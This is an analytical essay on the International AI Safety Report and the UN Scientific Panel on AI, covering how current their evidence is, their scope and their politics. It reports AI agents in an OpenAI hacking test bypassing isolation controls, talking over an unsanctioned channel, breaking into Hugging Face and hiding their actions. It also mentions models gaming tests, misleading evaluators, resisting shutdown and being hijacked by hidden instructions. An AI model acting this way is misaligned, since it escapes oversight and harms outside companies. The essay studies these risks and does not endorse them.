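The writing period for the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024, 55 days before publication. The 2026 edition draws on evidence from before December 2025 and was published 65 days after the end of November. The interim report, published in May 2024, cites a paper from April 2024, so its gap was probably no longer than these. The two IPCC reports discussed earlier had gaps of about five and six months. The Safety Report is faster partly because no government has to approve it and because it can use preprints on the day they appear.

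The text fell behind within those 55 days. Later in December 2024, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio left the main text as it was and added a Chair's note near the front. He wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, himself included, "thought was out of reach until recently". He said readers should consider the report's risk assessments with the understanding that AI had gained capabilities since they were written. He also wrote that there was no public information about what o3 could do in real use, and nothing to confirm or rule out major new risks.

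A signed note is a good way to handle late news, because one person can write it quickly and readers know whose judgement it is. But the note did not revise the report's assessments. Bengio thought the results could have profound implications for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, yet readers had to work out for themselves which paragraphs were no longer accurate.

The wait for the next edition was much longer than the gap before publication. When the 2026 edition came out, the newest evidence in its predecessor was 14 months old. The Key Updates were meant to shorten that wait. In the foreword to the first, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace" and that significant changes sometimes came within weeks.

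That update appeared nine months after the report, and the second followed a month later. Readers therefore went most of the year without new text and then received three publications in about four months. The updates are also selective, with the first covering capabilities and some of the resulting risks, and the second covering safeguards. In the second, Bengio and colleagues report that at least 12 companies had published plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, more than double the number a year before. They also report that skilled attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. A minister who had read only the January edition would have missed both findings.

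### The arithmetic of outdated evidence

How much a gap matters depends on how fast AI is improving. One measure is the length of task that an AI agent can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In the first Key Update, Bengio and colleagues report that the best result on a set of software and reasoning tasks rose from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. That is at least a 6.7-fold increase, or a doubling every 4.4 months or less.

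Suppose the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months. If the evidence is *t* months old, agents can now complete tasks 2<sup>*t*/4</sup> times as long as the evidence shows. That factor is about 2.8 after six months and 8 after a year.

A stricter measure gives a slower rate. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By that measure, task length grew roughly threefold or slightly more in a year. The table shows both rates.

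| Age of the evidence | Example | Growth if length doubles every four months | Growth if length triples every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Either full edition on the day it came out | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | The 2026 edition at the end of May 2026 | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | The 2026 edition at the end of November 2026 | 8 times | 3 times |
| 14 months | The 2025 edition just before the next one | 11.3 times | 3.6 times |

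At either rate, the delay before publication matters much less than the wait for the next edition. Cutting that delay from two months to one would have made little difference to someone reading the report a year later. An update halfway through the year would have helped far more.

The measure has serious limits. It depends heavily on how often an agent has to succeed, which is presumably why figures for much the same period range from half an hour to several hours. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, used the more impressive end of that range, citing tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours". Someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a payroll needs the figure for reliable work, but the higher figure may matter more to someone worried about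 hackers, because an attacker who can try again doesn't need to succeed every time.

The tasks are also more clearly defined than most real work. Bengio and colleagues cite a simulated small software firm in which the best agents finished only 30% of 175 office tasks, and a test of open-ended web errands, such as planning trips, in which the best model succeeded 12% of the time. There is some weaker evidence of similar growth in other fields, such as operating a computer by sight, but agents start from a lower level there.

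Task length does not measure danger, and an agent that can work on its own for eight times as long is not eight times as likely to do harm. Much of the Safety Report also ages slowly. Its explanation of how developers train a model will still be useful after a year, although a statement about what agents cannot do may be wrong within weeks. The smooth curve also hides jumps. If task length doubles every four months, it should have grown by a factor of only about 1.4 in the 55 days before the 2025 edition came out, yet in that period o3 passed a test that the Chair had recently thought out of reach.

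### Its record as a warning

The editions show how expert judgement changed over 21 months:

| Subject | Interim report, May 2024 | First Key Update, October 2025 | Second full edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | No substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated work | AI could find flaws in software but was weak at carrying out whole attacks alone | Criminals and state-linked groups were actively using AI |
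| Behaviour under testing | Tests often missed hazards | In a few laboratory studies, models detected a test or misled evaluators | Models more often detected tests and found loopholes in them |
| Loss of control | Current AI lacked the necessary capabilities | Laboratory findings made oversight harder, with unclear meaning for real use | Current systems lacked the capabilities but were improving in relevant areas |

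The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 discussed agents in general terms, noting that many companies were investing in them and that sophisticated ones would bring "both additional benefits and additional risks". The report published a year later was more specific. It said that agents "pose heightened risks because they act autonomously", which makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm. It also warned that models which recognise tests and exploit their loopholes could allow dangerous capabilities "to go undetected before deployment". In an interview with Transformer published on the day of the later report's launch, Yoshua Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

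In July 2026, five months after that edition, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The report had described almost every element of the incident: agents acting without supervision, AI that could find weaknesses in software, and misbehaviour under testing. OpenAI and Hugging Face had both reviewed the draft, so people at both companies had been able to read about the danger months in advance.

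The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report makes clear, in its statements about testing and autonomy, that the danger of AI agents attacking an outside company was growing. But its summary gives no date or probability for such an attack, and names no level of capability at which developers should expect one. Companies can decide what to study once they know the type of risk, but to decide what to do this month they also need to know whether it is near.

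The International AI Safety Report also anticipated harm at a different stage, after a company had released a model with a dangerous capability that tests had missed. In July the harm came during the test, from agents that customers could not yet have been using in that setting. A company that took the February statement seriously would have made its tests harder to fool, which is sensible but does little to keep an agent from escaping the test.

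The first Key Update had come closer to a judgement about timing, but that judgement held up poorly. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI was still weak at carrying out complete attacks without human guidance, so people working with AI were the "primary near-term threat". This was a fair reading of the evidence at the time. Late in 2025, hackers who some believe were sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code in an attack, the kind of collaboration the update described. But nine months after the update, AI agents broke into a company that nobody had asked them to attack. Whether the judgement was wrong depends on how long the "near term" is, which the update did not specify.

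The same update cites a better-timed statement, a forecast by the UK National Cyber Security Centre that AI will "almost certainly" make hacking more effective by 2027, with a stated probability of 95–100%. The forecast is broad, but it has a date, a probability and an official source, so anyone can later check whether it was right. The 2026 edition drew on work with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and with the OECD on four scenarios for 2030. This work also moves towards better-timed statements, but the scenarios range from stagnation to acceleration, so a security team cannot use them to decide what to prepare for next.

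The February statement that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control is harder to judge. The report defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". OpenAI did stop its agents, so the break-in probably falls short of that definition, and the statement may still have been true in July. It was less useful by then, however, because a reader would naturally take "current systems" to mean those of July, while the report had assessed those of the previous autumn. Its evidence was more than seven months old. If the length of task that agents could complete doubled every four months, it would have grown about 3.6 times in the meantime.

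The International AI Safety Report could not fairly have been expected to predict the month, because it relied on published evidence and people inside the company that built the agents knew of their abilities first. But it could have given rough odds without any secret information, for example the odds that an agent under test would cause harm outside the test within a year. Experts would have disagreed about the number, but companies would still have learned more from a wide range than from a statement that the risk was growing.

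### Objections to its scope and authorship

Seoighe objected mainly to the interim report's tone, which he called "excessively negative". He acknowledged that the text described the future of AI as open, but thought policymakers might still conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did, and so pay less attention. Bengio and his co-writers had said that "nothing about the future of AI is inevitable" and that they had set out to cover risks rather than benefits. These statements answer a complaint about balance better than one about how readers would react. Nobody seems to have tested how policymakers reacted to the report. The summary of the 2026 edition was not too alarming about loss of control.

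The 2026 summary makes one result sound more dramatic than the first Key Update did. The Key Update says that an AI system in a competition found 77% of the "synthetic" vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that the organisers had planted. The summary, apparently describing the same result, says the system found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". Both may be accurate, since the organisers could have planted the flaws in real programs, but the summary's wording makes the feat sound closer to ordinary hacking. A line-by-line check of the kind the IPCC uses might have caught the change, but it would have taken weeks.

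Seoighe also wanted wider coverage, including AI's effects on education and democracy, and assessments of its impact on human rights before deployment. Bengio and colleagues instead narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped separate treatment of bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. They reasoned that uncertainty is greatest at the frontier, so a careful review is most valuable there, and that the UN Panel would consider the broader effects.

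This division of labour saves the writers time, but the UN Panel did not publish its first report until July 2026, so for five months only the older edition covered the broader subjects. Narrowing the report's scope also removed the 2025 edition's section on market concentration. In the interview with Transformer, Bengio said that the use of AI to build monopolies or entrench politicians in power gets less attention than it deserves. As Chair, he had the final say and could have kept that subject in, though he may have had good reasons for leaving it to others.

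A sceptical reader may also wonder whether the Chair's final say lets one man's views shape the text, since Bengio is well known for his concern about extreme risks and runs LawZero, a non-profit organisation that works on safer AI. The best reply is the range of views among his colleagues. Casper and Bommasani, who disagree about how much evidence governments should have before they regulate AI, both helped write the 2026 edition. Kapoor was also a writer, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. Both have argued that estimates of the probability of catastrophe mean little, so they would probably have challenged an exaggerated claim about it. Readers still have to trust that the Chair listened to them, because the published text does not include the reviewers' comments or the writers' answers.

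Almost all of the writers work at institutions in North America or Europe, while most of the experts from Africa, Asia and Latin America sit on the panel or among the senior advisers, where they can comment on the report but not decide its contents. India's minister of information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, who wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition, closely ties AI safety in poorer countries to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data. Neither topic has its own section in this narrower edition. Including more writers from those countries would probably have helped, and would not have required giving any government a veto.

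Companies' involvement has changed too. Bengio kept them out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, although Japan's panel member worked for Sony. He then invited them to submit evidence for the full version, reasoning that they drive most advances in AI and do much of the research on its risks. Fourteen companies reviewed the 2025 edition, and 18 reviewed the 2026 edition. OpenAI joined the reviewers in 2026, while Zhipu, the only Chinese developer among the 2025 reviewers, left. Reviewing a draft lets a company correct mistakes about its products. The company can also mention what it has seen in its own tests, but the procedure doesn't require it to.

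## The UN Scientific Panel on AI and its preliminary report

The UN Panel can't make companies share what they know either, but unlike the Safety Report, it has a mandate from the General Assembly, in which all 193 UN members have a vote. The Assembly created the Panel by consensus in August 2025. Less than six months later, the United States opposed the appointment of the Panel's experts. The Panel met anyway, and on 1 July 2026 it published a preliminary report on subjects ranging from child safety to loss of control.

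### How governments set it up

The High-level Advisory Body on AI, which recommended the Panel, was a temporary expert group that UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up in October 2023. Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington writes that the group spent nearly a year looking for gaps in the international discussion of AI and concluded that the discussion needed a common factual basis. Governments took up its advice within weeks, in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. One reason was that few countries had any part in the existing talks. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) cites a UN count of 118 countries that had joined no influential international process on AI governance.

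The UN General Assembly created the Panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies and civil society discuss AI policy and hear the Panel's report.

Negotiators made the Panel more independent as they revised the text. The first draft, quoted in comments by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), had the Secretary-General appoint the chairs of an expert committee. The final text creates only one panel, whose members elect their own co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

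The UN invited applications for five weeks in the autumn of 2025 and received more than 2,600, about 65 for each place. Three UN bodies screened the candidates, and Guterres proposed 40 of them, 19 women and 21 men. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution doesn't list any conflict as disqualifying.

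On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed all 40 members by 117 votes to 2, for terms ending on 11 February 2029. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 countries did not vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, Ukraine objected to the Russian member because of his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

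### What the Panel may do

The resolution calls for one report a year summarizing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The report should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The Panel may add short "thematic briefs", set up working groups as needed and consult outside experts informally. It has no power to collect data, inspect AI systems or demand test results. The resolution doesn't mention warnings, although the United Nations' *FAQ* about the Panel calls it an "early-warning system and evidence engine".

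The Panel is not allowed to deal with military AI. The June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) stated only that the resolution itself did not cover military uses. By July, the draft had extended the limit to all of the Panel's work, and the final resolution kept that wording. The limit is in the preamble rather than the numbered decisions, but the Panel treats it as binding.

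The Panel leaves out autonomous weapons and malicious military uses of chemistry and biology. It can assess whether AI might help a terrorist group make a pathogen, but not whether AI might help a government's weapons programme do the same. A model that can help one can presumably help the other, and testers who find such an ability cannot know which kind of user will exploit it first.

The resolution provides no new budget. It directs the Secretary-General to support the Panel from existing resources and encourages states, companies and foundations to contribute, on condition that the UN makes the contributions public. The donors to the first report were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and included no AI companies.

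Governments were wary of the UN's own staff too. Oweke writes that UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and sometimes give governments self-serving advice. Governments therefore wanted several agencies to support the Panel, not just the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies. Three people at the United Nations University help with drafting and report to the Panel on content. The UN says that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work and that no UN office reviews or approves the findings.

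### Why the United States voted against it

The United States let the founding resolution pass without a vote. At the same meeting, it demanded a vote on a different text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. By February 2026, it wanted a vote on the Panel too.

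The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". She said her government would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the UN had not been open about how it chose the members. The American delegation also told the Assembly that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

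The charge of overreach is weak against the Panel, which cannot regulate anything. It is slightly stronger against the Dialogue, to which the United States also objected. Under the resolution, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue are to hold talks among governments and agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. These would not bind anyone, but they would be a step beyond sharing evidence, towards a common policy.

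Guterres and the Panel have also made the complaint easier to repeat. At the launch of the report, Guterres told governments "Do not wait" and warned about AI advancing without shared rules (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). In the report, the Panel calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists. It also writes that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating how systems work, which is hard to reconcile with its mandate to avoid prescribing policy.

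Authoritarian influence is harder to rule out. China has two members and Russia has one, which is too few to control a text that needs broad agreement among 40 people. All the members have promised not to take instructions from any government, but outsiders can't easily check whether they keep that promise.

The UN published its criteria for selecting panel members and held an open call, but it gave no reasons for individual choices in its account of the selection. The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries, had insisted on a transparent process, though it welcomed the resulting list.

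Two American professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the Panel despite their government's opposing vote. The Panel, like the Safety Report, has therefore lost little expertise. But the American government now has little reason to pass developers' test results to a body it opposes.

### Four months' work

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026, 189 days after the resolution, and elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs. It published its report 120 days after that meeting. Members met in person for three days and held more than 60 meetings online. The newest sources in the report date from May 2026, so its latest evidence was one or two months old at publication, about the same as for the Safety Report.

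The Panel worked fast partly because it could build on the Safety Report. It cites the 2026 edition for some of its central claims, including the evidence dilemma and the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Bengio also belongs to both bodies, so a government that finds the same warning in both reports should not count it as two independent findings.

The table gives one finding for each of the Panel's seven domains, along with any related gaps listed in the report's last chapter.

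| Domain | A finding | What the Panel cannot yet say |
|---|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | In one study, the length of software tasks that agents can complete doubled every four to seven months | No gap listed |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that diabetes causes | No gap listed |
| The economy | Employment of young Americans in exposed jobs fell by about 15% relative to others, but Danish data show almost no effect | Whether gains on single tasks add up across an economy, and what happens to jobs |
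| Security, systems and the environment | Hidden instructions tricked widely used coding agents in up to 84% of attempts | How much AI raises the risk of deliberate pandemics, its full environmental cost, and the effects of its supply chain |
| Human rights, information and democracy | False claims from persuasive models worked as well as true ones | How private conversations with AI add up to effects on civic life |
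| Culture, autonomy and child safety | An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes | How effects on individuals build up over time |
| Management, governance and reliability | There are over 40 types of governance instrument | Whether they work |

The Panel reports that AI models' best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a deliberately hard test of 2,500 questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Their best score on a difficult mathematics test rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The Panel adds that models may have memorised published answers, and that many tests have become too easy to distinguish between very capable models.

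Its findings on safeguards are bleaker. Developers set their own danger thresholds, and nobody outside verifies them. Like the Safety Report, the Panel describes models' growing ability to recognise tests. It also cites laboratory studies in which some models broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. No reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. The central warning on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

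The Panel worked quickly, and its report contains two slips that a slower review would probably have caught, though neither affects a conclusion. The summary compares the jobs of 2018 with those of 1945, but the economics chapter gives the earlier year as 1940. The Panel also reports a "1,000% surge" in monthly security fixes for the Firefox browser, but the figures it gives, from 20 or 30 to 423, amount to an increase of at least 1,300%.

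### What "broad consensus" hides

The report represents "a broad consensus among its members", and no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous".

Under this rule one reluctant member can't hold up the text, so 40 people from different fields could finish in four months. A strong sentence could also stay in despite an objection. But readers can't tell a sentence that all 40 accept from one that a quarter of them reject. The Panel has no equivalent of the dissenting section that Ireland's representative used in the interim Safety Report, and no fixed scale of likelihood like the IPCC's.

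The Panel describes its job as documenting disagreement as well as consensus, and it does this for economics. It presents both forecasts that AI will add under 1% to productivity over ten years and a scenario in which output grows tenfold, and it explains which assumptions account for the difference. It gives much less detail on the gravest risks, writing that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" without including a probability, a range of opinion or a minority view.

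On the day of the vote, Britain's delegate urged the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. The resolution contains no guidance on these procedures. The IPCC's member states decide such rules together at a meeting, but Oweke writes that the UN Panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work them out without direction from governments. In its preliminary report, the Panel says how often its members met but not how they settled disputes.

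### The last chapter

The last chapter's list of gaps is one of the most useful parts of the report because it is specific. On biological and chemical weapons, for example, the Panel writes that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but that scientists poorly understand how large the danger is and under what conditions it could lead to a pandemic. A health ministry can at least fund the missing research.

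The list does not include loss of control, deception by AI systems, or hacking. The Panel presents the list as a set of examples, so the omissions may mean little. But in an earlier chapter it calls keeping agents controllable an unsolved problem and explains that models can mislead the people who test them. The last chapter does not indicate how sure the Panel is about loss of control.

Several of the gaps exist because nobody collects the data. There is no standard way to report the energy, water and minerals that AI uses over its lifetime, and studies of users look at single points in time rather than tracking changes over years. An observatory could fill these gaps, but the Panel's next steps don't include collecting data or setting up a channel for companies to report problems.

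The Panel plans further thematic briefs "on pressing issues as they arise". Its examples include the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, space, the courts and financial markets. Its September 2026 brief instead covered a real incident involving AI agents. This flexibility is welcome, but the Panel has set no rule for which events deserve a brief or how soon one should appear.

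### Whether breadth helps a warning

The mandate requires the Panel to cover opportunities as well as risks, and there was also political pressure to do so. China's delegate urged it to make capacity-building a "core issue", and other developing countries wanted a fair part in shaping AI governance. Many of these governments would have had little reason to read a report about loss of control alone. Fudan University's commentary praises the Panel for putting poorer countries at the centre of its analysis.

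Evidence from one domain can also strengthen a warning in another. The Panel recounts congressional testimony about a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after a chatbot playing a fictional character urged him to "come home". It treats this kind of flattery and agreement as a failure to align AI with human interests. If developers can't reliably stop a chatbot from encouraging a suicidal teenager, there is reason to doubt their control over agents that act for hours without supervision. The inference isn't conclusive, because the technical problems differ, but it rests on harm that has already happened and that any minister can understand.

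The report's breadth is a weakness because it puts urgent matters beside routine ones. Its list of nine items about AI agents includes both loss of control and the need for common payment protocols. The central warning about safeguards is also too broad to guide any particular official, because it covers every danger at once.

The report's most specific warning is in a box about hacking. According to the box, advanced models had found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers within weeks of testing, including one that had survived for 27 years in a system known for its security. The best score on a test of reproducing known flaws had risen from about 23% to 83% in a year. Developers had restricted access to these models, and the box warns that the flaws could be used to attack critical infrastructure if attackers obtained them. Anyone who runs a power grid or a hospital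 network would want to know this, but the box is on page 35, and the executive summary mentions neither the models nor the flaws. Later that month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Pouget and colleagues had expected a broad UN report to be slow. The preliminary report came out quickly, but its breadth made it thin. That was probably a reasonable tradeoff for a first report that many governments had to find worth reading. An opening page that ranked the dangers by urgency and listed who could act on each would have made it a stronger warning without requiring cuts elsewhere.

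The co-chairs partly made up for this at the launch, where they spoke for themselves and were clearer than the panel of 40 had been in the executive summary. In the press release from the United Nations (2026), Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as capabilities increase. Ressa said that humanity would fail to realise the promised gains if the world stayed on its present course.

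Guterres made a different case for the report, saying that it gives every government the same evidence. "We can no longer say we did not know," he said. Shared evidence matters for countries that cannot test AI themselves, but the Panel can share only what has been published, which excludes evidence that developers keep private.

### A definition without the makers

*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that the first pages of the Panel's report obscure who should act on its warning. The Panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". The OECD's 2019 definition mentioned "human-defined objectives" and systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023, and the European Union restored the second in its AI Act. The Panel's definition includes neither phrase and doesn't mention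 people.

Salvaggio fears that governments will copy the omission into their policies and lose sight of the companies responsible. The fear is reasonable, because the European Union took most of its wording from the OECD. Some of the Panel's other sentences also support him. For example, it writes that "AI chatbots have developed sycophancy" without mentioning that anyone trained them.

Outside the definition, though, the report clearly identifies who makes the decisions about AI systems. Salvaggio himself quotes a passage that attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions". The Panel also writes that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release, and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems.

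Salvaggio also links the definition to Bengio's concern with extreme risks, and says that warnings about such risks work as free advertising for the industry. They may, but a warning can benefit the industry and still be true. Bengio's views also can't explain the whole trend, since by Salvaggio's own account it began at the OECD.

### Distance from governments, and the 2027 report

Oweke sees the Panel's main task as keeping the right distance from governments. If they get too close, they damage its scientific credibility, but if they have no part in it, they may ignore its findings. The Panel keeps more distance from governments than the IPCC does. Their only role is to hear from it at the Dialogue and at up to two sessions of the General Assembly a year.

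At the end of its report, however, the Panel says it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", although the resolution gives governments no right to set any. This may just be politeness. But the Panel's 40 members have other jobs, and working on governments' requests would leave them less time for dangers that no government has asked about.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that without demonstrated independence the Panel is hard to distinguish from the many interest groups in AI governance. The UN can point to the members' promises and disclosures of interest, but the resolution requires only donations, not disclosures, to be made public. Publishing the disclosures would be easy and would also answer part of the American complaint.

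The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the report came out. The UN published the summary in its six official languages but the full text only in English and French, so some delegations had little chance to study the details. The next annual report, which the UN describes as the first comprehensive one, is due for the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027. The Panel plans to consult outside experts more widely before then. It will also have had more than a year since its first meeting, compared with four months for the preliminary report.

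By that time the newest evidence in the preliminary report will be a year old. Also in 2027, governments are due to review the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly may then decide whether the Panel continues in its present form. The Panel's members will be writing their first full report shortly before that review.

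## The UN Panel's brief on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The UN Panel can comment on events between its annual reports. Its first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, covers a July incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test at OpenAI. The brief is the first chance to see whether a panel whose members have to agree can respond quickly.

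OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could hack. The agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through an unapproved channel, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. Independent investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the channel between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

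### Sixty-seven days

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before the brief |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Unsanctioned activity by agents begins at OpenAI | 132 |
| 1 July | The UN Panel publishes its preliminary report | 82 |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | 72 to 70 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 67 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that the agents were its own | 62 |
| 29 July | Hugging Face's 23-page post-mortem is out | 54 |
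| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports | 26 |
| 21 September | The UN Panel publishes its brief | 0 |

Accounts of the incident give both 20 and 21 July as the date of OpenAI's response. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper that reconstructs the events, attributes the difference to OpenAI connecting its tests with the intrusion on 20 July and telling the public a day later. The paper also puts the first steps of the attack slightly earlier, on 10 July.

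The Panel's brief came 67 days after the first disclosure and 26 days after the detailed reports. The Panel could do little about the 41 days before those reports came out. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion, but the company did not yet know which model was behind it. After OpenAI came forward, AI executives demanded more detail. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions.

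Hugging Face's post-mortem, to which OpenAI contributed, came out much sooner, and Fortune (2026) described it on 29 July. But Hugging Face could see only what the agents had done to its own systems, and OpenAI had the records of what the agents had been trying to do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the agents' behaviour as outsiders, but OpenAI (2026) had arranged that work with them. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) dates their report to 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

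If a panel waits for the best evidence, the company under investigation largely determines when the panel can publish. In late July, the Panel could have published a page on what was and was not known, much as WHO did with its plain notice of 5 January 2020. Other developers running similar tests would have gained little from it, since they had read the news, but it might have been more useful to governments without technical staff, which had to judge for themselves whether the headlines were exaggerated.

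The longest delay came before anyone outside OpenAI knew that something was wrong. OpenAI's technical report has sections on agents that communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and on an outage that agents caused in early July. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* reported that on 1 July the Panel warned of losing control over AI systems as they become more autonomous and deceptive. By then the agents' communication in May, a real example, was 50 days old, and OpenAI had not published it. The messages would have shown the Panel's members that agents outside a published laboratory study were getting round the separation between tests, though they would not have proved that an attack was coming.

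The Panel's brief came 132 days after the first activity. The first disclosure came on day 65, and the detailed reports followed 41 days later. At most the remaining 26 days, about a fifth of the total, can fairly be attributed to the Panel's own work.

### What the brief concludes

The Panel's main finding is that three conditions for loss of control came together in a real system. In the brief's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio lists them as "a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it". The agents had a goal that OpenAI had not given them, they were good enough at hacking to pursue it, and the test environment had gaps.

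Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the Panel as finding failures in "network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response". According to *Deviant Machines*, Hugging Face's security software linked the first signs of the attack but did not rate the alert as critical or call the staff on duty.

If loss of control needs all three conditions, removing any one of them should prevent it. The test environment is the one a company can fix fastest, and the Panel agrees that the incident shows a need for better security. But it is more concerned about the agents' goals, because current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

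In the passages that Common Dreams quotes, the brief says that greater competence usually reduces failures caused by missing knowledge, misread requests or random mistakes. But it makes failures worse when a system consistently pursues the wrong goal, because the system gets better at planning, finding loopholes and hiding what it has done. The Panel therefore says that stopping the agents in July is no assurance that people will keep control of more capable ones, which might understand the safeguards and plan around them.

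That argument is sound but limited, because OpenAI ran the models with reduced safeguards in a test of hacking ability. OpenAI therefore deliberately supplied part of the capability and part of the environment. The incident is good evidence that agents can acquire goals nobody gave them and act on those goals outside a laboratory, but weaker evidence about products that customers use with normal safeguards.

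The finding also depends on what "loss of control" means. The Panel counts any case in which people can't reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. By that definition, the July incident may already have been a mild case, since nobody constrained the agents for several days. The Safety Report uses a stricter definition, and its 2026 edition found that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Much of the difference between the two texts comes from these definitions, though a minister who reads both could easily think that Bengio had changed his mind.

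The press release is less careful in one place. The Panel writes that the incident "leaves open whether" today's safeguards will work against agents that understand them. In the next sentence it says that, in simple terms, "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which treats the open question as settled. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) and Common Dreams both put the second claim in their headlines.

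### No odds, no dates, no advice

The Panel does not estimate in its brief how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Both positions are reasonable, since one incident shows that something can happen but not how often, and nobody has published how many comparable tests ended without trouble.

A reader can't tell from the brief whether to act this month or this decade. Even without estimating odds, the Panel could have listed the signs that would make its members more worried, so that safety institutes could watch for them. One such sign might be agents hiding their activity from a developer for weeks in ordinary use, rather than in a test.

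The mandate of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI bars it from prescribing policy, so its brief makes no recommendations. The Panel's web page for the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, presents practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as "possible options for decision-makers". These include incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards in case one fails. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* mentions one of the brief's layers, activity logs that are hard to tamper with.

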